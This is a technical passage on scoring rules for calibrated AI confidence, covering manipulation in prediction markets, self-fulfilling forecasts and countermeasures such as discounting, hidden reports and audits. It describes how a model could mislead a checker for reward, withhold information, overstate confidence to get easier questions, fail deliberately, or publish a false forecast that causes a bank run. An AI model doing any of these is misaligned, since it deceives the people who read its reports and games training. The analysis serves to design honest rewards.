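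The bins used to compute ECE can also be plotted as a reliability diagram, which shows observed accuracy against stated confidence. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains, points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence and points above it indicate underconfidence. An average Brier score doesn't distinguish the two. Even as a diagnostic, ECE should be reported with a measure of discrimination such as AUROC.

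Using calibration error as a reward is riskier. Tan and colleagues name another recent calibration reward that, like DCPO's absolute-error reward, isn't proper. It favours a low area under the risk–coverage curve, which shows a model's error rate as it goes on to answer questions it is less sure about.

One variant of DCPO comes close to rewarding low calibration error directly. It compares the model's confidence with the success rate of eight attempts at the same problem. Ma and colleagues found that it did well on MATH-500, a fairly easy set for their model, with an ECE of 0.038 against 0.049 for standard DCPO, which also uses each attempt's own result. On the harder AIME 2025 competition problems, the variant's ECE was 0.433, against 0.130 for standard DCPO. A likely reason is that the group's success rate gives correct and incorrect attempts the same target, so the model gets no signal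 to tell them apart. The model can't have been correcting past errors, because it doesn't see the outcomes of its other attempts.

Developers who choose among saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, also optimise the measure they use to choose. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with image classifiers saved at many points in training. With the usual calibration errors, more accurate checkpoints could look better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins, and in one comparison the trend reversed between 5 bins and 2,000. With measures that are truthful in the batch setting, more accurate checkpoints had lower calibration error whatever the number of bins.

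To measure a classifier's confidence in its chosen answer, Lu and colleagues had to add a small penalty for wrong answers, for the same reason that RLCR adds a reward for correctness to the Brier score. With this penalty, the measure ranks calibrated models in the same order as RLCR's expected reward.

Lu and colleagues rescaled every checkpoint's probabilities before comparing them, and their guarantee assumes that little miscalibration remains. They warn that this assumption may not hold for language models after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. A developer comparing such models would do better to choose the one with the best average Brier or log score on held-out questions, and to use ECE to see what kind of errors remain.

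## What prediction markets show about forward-looking reporters

Economists have studied forecasters who earn a proper score and can report more than once. In a prediction market, traders bet on a future event, and the price serves as a shared forecast. Robin Hanson designed a version in which a scoring rule sets the payments. In such a market, a myopic trader, who thinks only about the present trade, reports honestly, but a trader who plans to trade again may do better by waiting, or by misleading the others and then profiting from correcting their mistakes.

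### Payment for improving a forecast

Hanson's design, the market scoring rule, keeps one current forecast that any trader may replace. When the outcome Y arrives, a trader who changed the forecast from r′ to r receives

S(r, Y) − S(r′, Y).

*Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets* (Ghoneim and Williamson, 2012) gives the example of a software company that wants to know whether a program will come out in March or June. The market uses the log score and opens at 50% for March. The first trader believes the probability of March is 40% and moves the forecast there. This trade earns ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 if the release is in June and loses 0.22 if it is in March, so the trader's expected profit is 0.02. A second trader, who believes the probability is 70%, then moves the forecast from 40% to 70% and expects to earn 0.18.

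The second trader expects a larger profit because the forecast being replaced was further from what that trader believes. An honest trader's expected profit equals the score the trader would expect to lose by reporting the previous forecast instead of their own belief. Each trader in effect pays the previous trader's score, so the organiser pays only the difference between the last forecast's score and the opening forecast's score. In a yes-or-no market that opens at 50%, this is at most ln 2, or about 0.69.

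A trader who trades only once does best by reporting honestly, because the scoring rule S is proper and the trader can't change r′, the forecast it replaces. This argument fails for a trader who returns later, because the forecast it replaces then may depend on its own earlier report.

### When Alice trades twice

In the standard test case, Alice trades first, then Bob, then Alice again. Suppose a product has two components, each of which is ready half the time, independently of the other. Alice knows whether her component is ready, and Bob knows whether his is. The product launches on time with probability 90% if both are ready, 50% if one is and 10% if neither is. The market opens at 50% and uses the log score. Alice's component is ready, so she puts the probability of an on-time launch at 70%.

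If Alice reports 70%, Bob combines her information with his own and moves the forecast to 90% or 50%. Either forecast is correct, so Alice has nothing left to correct. Her expected profit is 0.082, all from the first trade.

If Alice reports 30%, as though her component weren't ready, she expects to lose 0.257 on that trade. If Bob believes her, he then moves the forecast to 50% when it should be 90%, or to 10% when it should be 50%. Alice corrects him and earns 0.439 on average, for a net gain of 0.183. If she instead leaves the forecast at 50%, lets Bob report what he knows, and adds her own information at the end, she earns 0.102.

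Now change what the two of them know. A software patch is equally likely to work or fail, and Alice and Bob each review it. Each reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Alice's review is favourable, so she again believes 70%, but the best strategy is different:

| Alice's first report | Total profit, two components | Total profit, two reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (honest) | 0.082 | **0.082** |
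| 50% (she waits) | 0.102 | 0.069 |
| 30% (false, and Bob believes it) | **0.183** | 0.031 |

If Alice and Bob each write a review, Bob can partly infer what Alice knows from his own review, so her information loses value if she waits. If they each know about a different component instead, Bob can't learn about Alice's component from his own, and her information is worth more after he has reported.

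*Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) describes this difference in terms of substitutes and complements. If we measure the value of information by the expected profit from using it to correct the opening forecast, either person's information alone is worth 0.082 in both examples. The two components together are worth 0.184, which is more than the sum of their separate values, so they are complements. The two reviews are substitutes because together they are worth only 0.152.

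### When honest trading is an equilibrium

Chen and colleagues proved general results for markets that use the log score and have risk-neutral traders who know how everyone's information relates to the outcome. Honest traders here are those who move the forecast to their true belief at the first opportunity. In an equilibrium, no trader can gain by changing only their own strategy, and everyone correctly interprets the others' trades given the strategies behind them.

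- **Information that is independent given the outcome.** Honest trading is the unique equilibrium, as long as every piece of information changes its owner's belief and different pieces lead to different beliefs. The two reviews are of this kind. The result holds for any finite number of traders and trades. If trading could go on for ever, honest trading is still the only equilibrium that ends after finitely many trades.
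- **Information that is independent unconditionally.** Honest trading is not an equilibrium if anyone trades more than once, as long as each person's information still matters whatever the others know. The two components are of this kind. If trading could go on for ever, no equilibrium reveals all the information in a finite number of trades.

The proof for the first case uses the fact that Alice and Bob share a fixed total. Whatever Alice says first, the last forecast will combine everything they both know, so she maximises her own profit by minimising Bob's. When their information is independent given the outcome, Bob's expected profit equals

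H(Bob's information | Alice's report) − H(Bob's information | outcome),

where H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier. Alice can't affect the second term. She makes the first as small as possible by revealing everything she knows, because that leaves the least uncertainty about what Bob will add.

In the second case, one can calculate how much a lie gains if Bob expects honesty. Suppose Alice's true information is a and she pretends it is a′. Write D(p ‖ q) for the misreporting cost of q at a belief of p under the log score. Compared with honesty, the lie gains

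average over b of D(pₐb ‖ pₐ′b) − D(pₐ ‖ pₐ′),

where b is Bob's information, pₐb is the right forecast given both pieces, and pₐ is the right forecast given Alice's alone. The first term is what she earns by correcting Bob, and the second is what the lie costs her on the first trade. Since b is independent of a, averaging the forecasts in the first term over b gives exactly the forecasts in the second. The cost D is convex, so the average of the costs is at least the cost between the averages. In the component example, the two terms are 0.439 and 0.339, and the lie gains 0.10.

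These two kinds of information don't overlap, but they don't cover every case. In *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, Gao, Zhang and Chen examined information that is dependent whether or not the outcome is known, and showed that some markets with such information also have honest equilibria.

The choice of scoring rule matters here, even though every strictly proper rule favours the same answer for a single report. With the Brier score, Alice's total in the component example is 0.04 whichever of the three reports she makes first. Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, found the opposite effect when traders forecast a continuous quantity from normally distributed signals. When the signals are equally precise and there is no prior information, honesty is an equilibrium under the log score for any correlation from −0.5 up to, but not including, 1. Honesty is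 never an equilibrium under the quadratic score, the continuous version of the Brier score, because that score limits Alice's loss from a wildly false first report to less than she gains by correcting it afterwards.

### When Bob suspects a bluff

The false report in the table is so profitable because Bob believes it. If Alice always lied in this way, a sensible Bob would stop believing her. Chen and colleagues worked out an equilibrium with bluffing for a small game in which Alice and Bob each see a fair coin flip and the market forecasts whether both coins landed heads. If Alice sees tails, she knows the answer is no. They allowed her only two first moves in that case, trading honestly or trading as if she had seen heads.

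In equilibrium, when Alice has tails, she pretends to have heads one third of the time. If she appears to have heads and Bob has heads, he moves the forecast only to 75%, because she might be bluffing. Alice loses ln 2 on her first trade by bluffing instead of being honest. Correcting the forecast later earns her ln 4 if Bob has heads, which happens half the time, so the average gain equals the loss and she has no reason to bluff more or less often.

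That game doesn't let Alice wait. Gao and colleagues removed such restrictions and found that Alice waits in every equilibrium if the traders' information is unconditionally independent and some technical conditions hold. She leaves the forecast at the prior probability, so Bob learns nothing from it. In markets with more traders, each withholds information until those who finish earlier have made their last trade. The final forecast still combines all the traders' information, but the market's forecast may contain very little of it until just before the end. That is too late for an engineer who wants to stop a failing run early.

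Anunrojwong, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion*, explain why Alice doesn't need Bob to be gullible. They compare her first trade to Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender decides in advance what to reveal to a receiver who draws the correct conclusions from it. If Alice had to announce a reporting rule and stick to it, she would choose the one that minimizes Bob's expected profit. Anunrojwong and colleagues proved that the ordinary market, where she makes no such commitment, has approximate equilibria, as close to exact as one likes, in which she follows this rule almost exactly. Depending on the information, the best rule may reveal everything, nothing or something in between. They give efficient ways to compute it, but only for restricted cases, such as when Alice has a small, fixed number of possible signals.

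A trader can profit from a very small lie when the next trader follows a fixed rule. In another of Ghoneim and Williamson's examples, the second trader privately believes March has a 70% chance and adds ten points to whichever month the current forecast favours. The first trader believes March has a 40% chance but reports 51%, for an expected loss of only 0.004. The second trader then moves the forecast to 80%, and the first corrects it to 40%. The first trader's net profit is 0.378, compared with 0.192 for letting the second trader report 70% and then correcting that. The example probably overstates the gain, since the first trader's belief stays at 40% even after seeing what the second trader thinks.

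### What it costs to restore honesty

Chen and colleagues proposed reducing the payments as trading goes on. In the version they analysed, Alice and Bob take turns trading, and each round of two trades counts for δ times as much as the one before, with δ between 0 and 1, so waiting and correcting earn less. They proved that the forecast approaches the right one in every equilibrium, even when the traders' information is unconditionally independent, but not that traders become honest under this rule.

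The argument is about how much profit the traders can leave for later. In equilibrium, each must expect at least as much as an honest first trade on private information alone would earn. If they left a lot of information unrevealed, most of the remaining profit would arrive in later rounds, at a discount, and there wouldn't be enough to give both traders that minimum. After k rounds, the expected misreporting cost of the current forecast is therefore at most

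(V − Vₐ − V_b) / (1 − δᵏ),

where V is the value of both pieces of information together, and Vₐ and V_b are their values alone. In the component example, the top line is about 0.019. With δ = 0.5, at most 0.039 of the original 0.184 remains after one round.

Let c be the lowest value that the ratio (Vₐ + V_b)/V can reach as the game continues. If c is above zero, applying this bound repeatedly gives exponential convergence. For example, if c and δ are both 0.9, the remaining error falls by a factor of at least 1.9 every four trades. When the pieces of information are worth little separately, c is small and the guarantee is weak.

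Ban's version of discounting makes honest and prompt reporting an equilibrium. Chen and colleagues apply the same discount to the new forecast and the one it replaces. Ban instead weights every forecast by the time at which its author made it:

k(t)·S(r, Y) − k(t′)·S(r′, Y),

where t is the time of the new forecast, t′ is the time of the old one, and k decreases over time. What a trader pays is still exactly what the previous trader receives. The argument that Alice gains only at Bob's expense therefore continues to hold, and Ban used it to show that a steep enough discount works under fairly mild conditions.

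How steep the discount must be depends on the forecasters' information. With the equally precise normal signals described above and a correlation of −0.8, Ban's formula requires an early forecast to have at least 2.5 times the weight of the next. At −0.95 the factor is 10. An organiser seldom knows these correlations, and a discount that is certain to be steep enough soon leaves late forecasts with almost no weight. If weights halve with each forecast, the tenth has 1/512 of the weight of the first. Ban suggests resetting the weights at unannounced times.

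No discount can make an expert report early when two pieces of information together reveal the exact answer. In Ban's example, every signal equals the true value plus or minus the same unknown error, each with probability one half. One signal doesn't reveal the value, but the average of two different signals does. An expert gets a signal on Sunday, the public gets one on Monday, and the expert gets another on Tuesday. If the expert speaks on Sunday, the public has a 50% chance of knowing the answer on Monday, whereas staying silent gives the expert a 75% chance of announcing it on Tuesday. The log score for naming a continuous value exactly is unlimited, so the expert gains by waiting under any finite discount.

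Two other designs by Ban avoid discounting. One gives every trader the score of the final forecast, so nobody profits from another's mistake. But traders have no reason to act early, and people who know nothing can join and collect the same reward, so the organiser's total payout has no limit. The other design gives each trader the lowest profit from any of their trades. A second trade can lower this reward but never raise it, so traders make one honest forecast and stop, and the market doesn't receive any information they learn later.

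Ghoneim and Williamson want honesty to be each trader's best strategy even if other traders lie. They pay each trader only for their last report and compare it with what other traders privately believed before anyone influenced them. To remove any advantage from timing, they choose the comparison most favourable to the trader. Payments no longer cancel from one trader to the next, so the worst-case cost grows in proportion to the number of traders.

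In their final version, each trader also reports two beliefs, one before and one after outside influence, and is paid for whichever earns more once the outcome is known. Paying for the better one seems to defeat the purpose, because a trader could report near-certainty of "yes" as one belief and near-certainty of "no" as the other, and be rewarded for a confident correct forecast whatever happened.

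### Experiments with real traders

Jian and Sami tested the theory most directly, in laboratory experiments with market scoring rules. They varied whether participants' information was independent given the outcome or unconditionally independent, and whether everyone knew the trading order in advance. Gao and colleagues report that when the order was fixed and known, traders behaved as Chen and colleagues had predicted. This suggests that people bluff or wait strategically when they can reason about who will trade next and what that person knows.

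Other experiments tested whether traders can push a market's price away from its proper level. These used double auctions, where traders deal with one another and no scoring rule sets the payments. Gao and colleagues describe the results as mixed. Hansen, Schmidt and Strobel found evidence of successful manipulation in political markets. Prices were robust in Camerer's field experiment with racetrack betting, the laboratory markets of Hanson, Oprea and Porter, and Rhode and Strumpf's work on political markets. A robust price doesn't rule out bluffing, because a bluff only has to last until the next trader has acted on it, and the bluffer then helps to bring the price back.

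### Traders who decide the outcome

Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, consider traders who also help decide the event they forecast, such as members of a legislature who bet on a vote. In their model, Alice and Bob each have a private signal of 0 or 1. Alice trades first, Bob trades next with some known probability, and then both vote 0 or 1. The market opens at 0.5 and forecasts the average vote, which can be 0, 0.5 or 1. If Bob doesn't trade, he votes according to his signal.

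Once Alice has raised the forecast above 0.5, she gains most by voting 1, whatever her signal. If Bob trades, he also ignores his signal. Suppose the market uses the Brier score and Alice has moved the forecast to 0.75. If Bob votes 1, the average vote is 1, and he earns 0.0625 by raising the forecast to 1. If he votes 0, the average is 0.5, and he earns the same amount by lowering the forecast to 0.5. He gains more by voting 1 with Alice if her forecast is below 0.75, and by voting 0 if it is above.

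This leads to two kinds of equilibrium. In the collusive kind, Alice sets the forecast at exactly 0.75 or 0.25, and she and Bob share the profit from making the outcome extreme. In the honest kind, she reports her best estimate of the average vote, allowing for the chance that Bob trades and votes against her. Her report then usually reveals her signal, even though she is acting strategically. In the collusive equilibrium, it reveals only which way she expects Bob's signal to point.

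The probability that Bob trades determines which equilibrium occurs. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that his signal is 1. If he trades 10% of the time, she earns 0.131 by colluding and 0.114 by giving an honest estimate. If he trades 2% of the time, she earns 0.126 by colluding and 0.135 by being honest. Collusion earns her more once he trades more than about 4.6% of the time. The same calculation for other beliefs gives a threshold of at most about 13% with the Brier score, even if Alice is certain of Bob's signal. Forecasts therefore stay honest only when the other person who can affect the outcome is unlikely to have a stake in the market.

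Whenever Bob trades, his final forecast matches the outcome exactly. An evaluator who checked only these final forecasts would find perfect accuracy, even though the traders produced it by voting to suit their bets. An agent that both carries out a task and reports its confidence can do the same, for example by reporting a confidence of 0 and failing deliberately.

### From markets to a model and its checker

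Whether bluffing can pay a language model depends on what its reward compares. Let r₀ be the opening forecast, r₁ and r₃ Alice's two reports, and r₂ Bob's. Following Ban's proof, one can write her total profit as

[S(r₁, Y) − S(r₀, Y)] + [S(r₃, Y) − S(r₂, Y)].

A false first report lowers the score of r₁. It leaves r₃ unchanged as long as Alice can still work out Bob's information from what he says. All the profit from the lie therefore comes from the term −S(r₂, Y), because Alice earns more when Bob's forecast is worse.

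If a trainer scores each report on its own, as the Trajectory Proper Score does, this term disappears. The model's reward for correcting an error no longer depends on how bad the error was, so it gains nothing by planting one and then correcting it. Suppose a model in Alice's position reports 30% instead of 70%, hears from a checker, and then gives the right number. With log scores, it loses 0.339 on the first report and gains nothing on the second. Waiting doesn't help either, since a first report of 50% loses 0.082. The distinction between substitutes and complements no longer matters, and the trainer doesn't need discounts or payments that grow with the number of participants.

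This applies to a report's effect on someone else's forecast. A report might also lead the checker to run an extra test, which would make the model's later reports more accurate and could make up for what the model lost by lying earlier.

A model also gains nothing by correcting its own earlier report when the trainer rewards improvement, because the intermediate scores cancel over the episode. The risk arises when another party makes a forecast in between and that forecast becomes the baseline. Suppose an assistant sends an unscored opening message, a human or a second model then states a probability, and the assistant is rewarded for improving on it. In the component example, an honest opening message leaves nothing to improve, so the assistant earns 0. Saying nothing earns 0.102, and a false message that the checker believes earns 0.439. This reward is worse than the market, where Alice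 at least loses score on her false first report.

A checker that never changes during training is like a Bob who always believes Alice, so a model could keep gaining from the same lie. A checker that also learned would start to discount the model's messages, but the equilibrium results suggest that the model might then withhold information.

A trainer who must use an improvement reward has at least two options. One is to score the first report as well and credit each report only with its own reward. In the component example, the false report then gets −0.257 and the honest one 0.082, so training favours honesty. Another is to fix the baseline before the model produces any output, for example by recording the checker's estimate in advance. The model can still influence the checker's later estimates, but not the amount subtracted from its reward.

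Ban's group reward may also suit a team of models better than it suits a market. Its total payouts have no limit, which matters little when rewards are only numbers, and no model gains from another's error. But every model receives the same score, so the reward doesn't distinguish a model that supplied useful information from one that merely repeated the current forecast.

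## Reports that change the outcome or the next question

When a trainer scores each report on its own, a model no longer gains from misleading another forecaster, but it may still gain from what people do with its report. A confident report may lead an engineer to ask an easier follow-up question, which raises the model's later scores. It may also lead the engineer to help with the task, which changes the outcome the report was about.

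### The condition for honesty

Let p be the reporter's belief at some step, and let V(r) be the continuation value after a report of r, meaning the reward it can expect from the rest of the episode. Assume for now that the report can't change the outcome it forecasts. Honesty is then a best strategy exactly when, for every other report r,

V(r) − V(p) ≤ G(p) − G(r) − G′(r)(p − r).

The left side is what the reporter gains later by misreporting. The right side is the expected score it loses on the current report by misreporting, which is (r − p)² for the Brier score. The guarantee for a single report applies when V is the same for every r.

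If V changes smoothly with the report, the condition nearly always fails, because a small error lowers the expected score in proportion to its square but can raise V in proportion to the error itself. For example, if each extra ten percentage points of confidence adds 0.01 to the continuation value, the best report under the Brier score is five points above the belief. Doubling the weight on the report's score only halves the exaggeration.

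In a simple two-question example made up for this report, a model believes that its first answer has a 60% chance of being right. If it reports a confidence of 0.8 or more, the user asks an easy follow-up, which the model has a 95% chance of getting right. If it reports anything lower, the user asks a hard follow-up, which the model has a 50% chance of getting right. The model reports its confidence in the second answer honestly because that report affects nothing later.

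| First report | First score | Follow-up | Second score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | −0.24 | Hard | −0.25 | −0.49 |
| 0.8 | −0.28 | Easy | −0.0475 | −0.3275 |

The model loses 0.04 by overstating its confidence and gains 0.2025. It would benefit from any required overstatement below 0.45, because 0.45² is 0.2025. With the threshold at 0.8, a model with any belief between 0.35 and 0.8 would report exactly 0.8, so a user would learn very little from that number.

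At a belief of 0.6, overstating no longer raises the expected total reward once the first report weighs about five times as much as the second. At a belief of 0.75, the first report would need 81 times the weight, because reaching the threshold lowers its expected score by only 0.0025. A reward for correct answers strengthens the incentive to overstate. If the follow-up reward adds 1 for a correct answer to the Brier score, as in RLCR, an honest reporter expects 0.9025 from the easy question and 0.25 from the hard one. Even at a belief of 0.6, the first report would then need more than sixteen times the weight.

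Forecasters face a similar temptation when a system repeatedly picks one of them and each wants to be picked as often as possible. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) points out that they may misreport now to be picked much later. Its mechanism produces forecasts nearly as accurate as the best forecaster's beliefs, as long as nobody uses a strategy that is plainly worse than another. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) shows that a mechanism gives forecasters who care about any mixture of future rounds a reason to be honest exactly when it does so for those who care about only one, whichever round that is.

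In the two-question example, the gain disappears if training credits the first report only with its own score. This change doesn't help when a report affects the outcome it predicts, because the gain is then part of that report's own score.

### When a report changes its own outcome

Oesterheld and colleagues write the probability of the event as a function f(r) of the report. A report is self-fulfilling, or a fixed point, if f(r) = r, so that it is correct once its own effect counts. They treat this as the standard of honesty, since a reader can then rely on the number. Under the Brier score, the expected score of a report is

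−(r − f(r))² − f(r)(1 − f(r)).

A correct report makes the first term zero. The second term is the unpredictability of the outcome, which the reporter can reduce by moving the event's probability towards 0 or 1.

In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is

f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9),

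so 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-fulfilling. Reporting 10% or 90% earns an expected Brier score of −0.09. If the AI instead reports that a run is certain, the probability becomes 94.6% and the expected score is −0.054, the highest available. An AI that maximised its score would therefore publish a false report and very probably cause a run.

Small exaggerations raise the expected score for the same reason as before. At a self-fulfilling report, the slope of the expected score is G′(r)f′(r). This is zero only if a small change in the report has no effect on the probability, or if the report is at the lowest point of G, which is 0.5 for the Brier score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for f drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring report is self-fulfilling with probability zero, leaving aside reports of exactly 0 or 1. They also show that for any strictly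 proper rule and any report between 0 and 1, there is an f for which that report is the only self-fulfilling one but not the best-scoring one.

For two outcomes, the error of the best-scoring report satisfies

|r − f(r)| ≤ |f′(r)| · |G′(r)| / G″(r).

The error is at most the report's influence multiplied by the slope of G and divided by its curvature. For the Brier score, this bound is the influence times the report's distance from one half. If changing the report by ten points never moves the probability by more than two, the influence is at most 0.2 and the error is at most ten percentage points. If the influence is at most L, with L below 1, only one report is self-fulfilling, and the best-scoring report is within L/(2(1 − L)) of it.

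Suppose that the only self-fulfilling report is 0.7 and that the probability moves in proportion to the report, so f(r) = 0.7 + L(r − 0.7). The best reports under the Brier score are:

| Influence L | Best-scoring report | Resulting probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

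The error falls again when influence is high, because almost any report then nearly comes true and no report can exceed 1. Oesterheld and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two outcomes, where the largest errors matched the theoretical limit for influences up to 0.5.

They also ran 1,000 simulations with five outcomes and random linear effects, of which 948 finished. The error, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported and resulting lists of probabilities, had a mean of 0.100 and a median of 0.076. Most errors were far below the limit set by the strength of influence. The self-fulfilling report's distance from equal probabilities for all five outcomes predicted the errors better than the strength of influence did. These are toy models, but they suggest that errors of several percentage points wouldn't be unusual.

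Adding a reward for success can make exaggeration much worse, because a more confident report then earns reward by making success more likely, as well as by making the outcome more predictable. Under RLCR, an honest reporter's expected reward is G(p) = p², and the error limit becomes the influence times the report. With an influence of 0.2 in the example above, the report that maximizes reward rises from 0.77 to 0.93, although the task would then succeed only 75% of the time.

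### Two outcomes and three

The error limit is a reason to choose a scoring rule whose curvature is large compared with its slope. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for two outcomes, such a rule can make the error as small as one likes. If the slope of G is e^(Kr), the ratio of slope to curvature is 1/K, so the error is at most L/K. With an influence of L = 0.5, the error is at most five percentage points when K = 10 and at most one when K = 50.

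Such rules penalise the same error very differently at different probabilities. With K = 10, the penalty for a small error is about 150 times as large near 75% as near 25%. With K = 50, it is about 72 billion times as large, so a model would have almost no incentive to forecast accurately at the lower end. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a similar guarantee has this problem.

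With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every possible effect of a given strength that a report might have on the outcome. A report can then move sideways, along a curve on which an honest reporter's expected score stays the same. People's reactions to that move may make the outcome more predictable, and a steeper rule doesn't prevent this. The smallest error that any rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to the influence. When the influence is weak, the proven minimum is only about 1.3% of it, so the proof doesn't show that the errors must be serious. This limit applies to an agent that forecasts the type of failure, but not to one that forecasts only success or failure, because that agent has just two outcomes.

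### Choosing among correct reports

Even a rule that made every report correct could fail to favor the report that leads to the better outcome. Suppose a coding agent reports a 10% chance of success, the engineer stops helping, and nine in ten such tasks fail. If the agent had reported 90%, the engineer would have assigned a reviewer, and nine in ten would have succeeded. The engineer would much prefer the second report, but both are perfectly calibrated and have the same expected Brier score.

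A scoring rule can also give a higher expected score to the self-fulfilling report with the worse outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues note that, because G is convex, a self-fulfilling report that lies between two others never has the highest expected score. If the engineer's help raised success only to 80%, the expected Brier score would be higher for a report of 10% (−0.09) than for a report of 80% (−0.16). The agent would then report honestly but still bring about failure, because failure was easier to forecast.

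The long debate over whether social events are predictable has traditionally treated accuracy as the goal. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that accurate predictions can always be made efficiently, however they influence events, but that they are often undesirable. Its standard of accuracy comes from work on outcome indistinguishability, where predictions are judged, roughly, by whether a set of tests can distinguish predicted outcomes from real ones.

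Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects to an AI choosing among self-fulfilling reports, whatever its reason. He imagines a founder who asks an AI how likely her startup is to succeed, when investors will also read the answer. Reports of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate once investors acted on them, so the AI has to choose which of these becomes her actual chance of success.

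Heitzig proposes that the AI report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule. Whichever part of the set the reader acts on, the resulting probability must still be in the full set, and the AI reports the smallest such set. When answers are intervals and a mild condition holds, the set runs from the probability with no answer to the value that repeated questioning would reach. If the startup had a 30% chance with no answer and repeated questioning led to 10%, the answer would be "10% to 30%". The rule leaves the AI no choice about what to report, but Heitzig notes that sets are hard to elicit with proper scoring rules. The proposal is therefore better suited to a system that can already estimate people's reactions than to one that must learn from scores.

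### Heavier early weights and independent questions

Giving early reports more weight raises the penalty for misreporting until it exceeds the later gain, but it restores none of the premises behind the guarantee for repeated reports. As with discounting in markets, weights steep enough to do this soon leave late reports counting for almost nothing. Large weights can also reward deliberate failure unless the reward for success grows with them. Weighting doesn't help when a report changes its own outcome, because multiplying the score by five multiplies both the penalty and the gain.

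If the trainer chooses questions independently of the model's reports, the premise that reports don't change the later history holds again. In the two-question example, the trainer could choose the follow-up question with a coin flip. The model's expected second score would then be the same whatever it reported first, so honest reporting would be best even if training credited the first report with the total score.

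The drawback is that the questions no longer adapt to the model's confidence, and that adaptation may be the reason for asking about confidence. A trainer can compromise by letting the report determine the follow-up in only some episodes and choosing it by coin flip in the rest. If the report determines the follow-up in a fraction x of episodes, overstating confidence gains 0.2025x and loses 0.04, so it is a net loss when x is below about one fifth. The fraction must be smaller for beliefs closer to the threshold. In tasks with tools, the next step can depend on test results and the agent's actions, as long as it doesn't depend on the stated confidence. This only prevents the report from influencing later questions. The report can still change its own outcome if someone reads it and helps.

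### Hidden and unread reports

Developers can solve both problems by hiding the reports from everyone who acts or asks the next question. This is easy during training, since a program can record the reports and score them at the end. The program must also remove them from the text the agent reads at later steps, or the agent's behaviour may depend on them. But nobody can act on a hidden report, so developers can't use this method once the agent is deployed.

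A model trained with hidden reports may also behave differently when people start to read them. Hudson lists a similar case among four ways a model could exploit its influence, in which the model learns from historical data and then works in a setting where it has information that its forecasts affect outcomes. In the other three, the model searches for the forecast with the best expected score, population-based training or economic competition selects for high scores, or developers build powerful models by some process other than gradient-based updates.

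Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose hiding only a random few of the reports and scoring only those. They designed the scheme for a very powerful AI that answers questions and might manipulate its readers. With some small probability, an "erasure" occurs, and an automatic system scores the answer without showing it to anyone. Otherwise the reward is 0 and people read the answer. The reward is therefore

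I · S(r, Y),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. Because the AI earns nothing when people read the answer, it can't profit from their reactions. Its best report is the probability of the event given that nobody reads the report.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed the profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. The error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a prediction of 6 was published. A published prediction of 10.5 would have been self-fulfilling.

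Heitzig's objection applies here, because anyone who has read the report knows that its assumption, that nobody would read it, is false. How much this matters depends on the decision. An engineer deciding whether to step in needs the chance of success without help, which is what a forecast made on that assumption gives. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes a similar point about forecasts of future risks, which we want people to prove wrong. But the engineer's forecast is no use for deciding what to promise a customer after the engineer has stepped in.

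The scheme also has practical drawbacks. If erasures occur in 1% of episodes, the model learns only from that 1%. People must also be able to find out the result in the erased episodes, so a forecast about a medical treatment requires someone to give the treatment even when nobody has read the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second AI the same question after an erasure, because the first AI might then forecast the effects of the second one's answer.

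When an episode has several reports, by the same reasoning, a trainer should hide them all together, because any report left visible can still affect the outcome. Hiding each of five reports independently 10% of the time would leave all five unread in only one episode in 100,000. *Contest*, a post offering $1,000 for good questions to put to such an AI, adds that users can't have long discussions with it to clarify their terms. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a design in which erasures happen only in the AI's planning model, but that model must be good enough to stand in for the missing episodes.

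### Audits

An audit compares the report with an independent estimate of the right probability and penalises a difference. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds an expected penalty to the score that grows with the difference between the report and the original probability p. In his first model, the actual probability drifts towards the report, as in the table above. If the expected penalty is c(r − p)², the best report under the Brier score is

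p + L(2p − 1) / (2c + 2 − 4L),

provided that the denominator is positive and the result is between 0 and 1. With p = 0.7 and an influence of 0.2, a penalty of c = 1 lowers the best report from 0.767 to 0.725, and c = 10 lowers it to 0.704.

The best report gets closer to 0.7 but never reaches it. Chan proves that with any strictly proper rule and any finite penalty, an honest report isn't optimal unless p is 0, 0.5 or 1. As with the misreporting cost, the penalty for a small error is smaller than the gain, which grows in proportion to the error. In his second model, extreme forecasts make the outcome less certain, as when voters stay at home because their candidate seems sure to win. Reports then err in the opposite direction, towards 50%, so a trainer can't correct them without knowing how people react.

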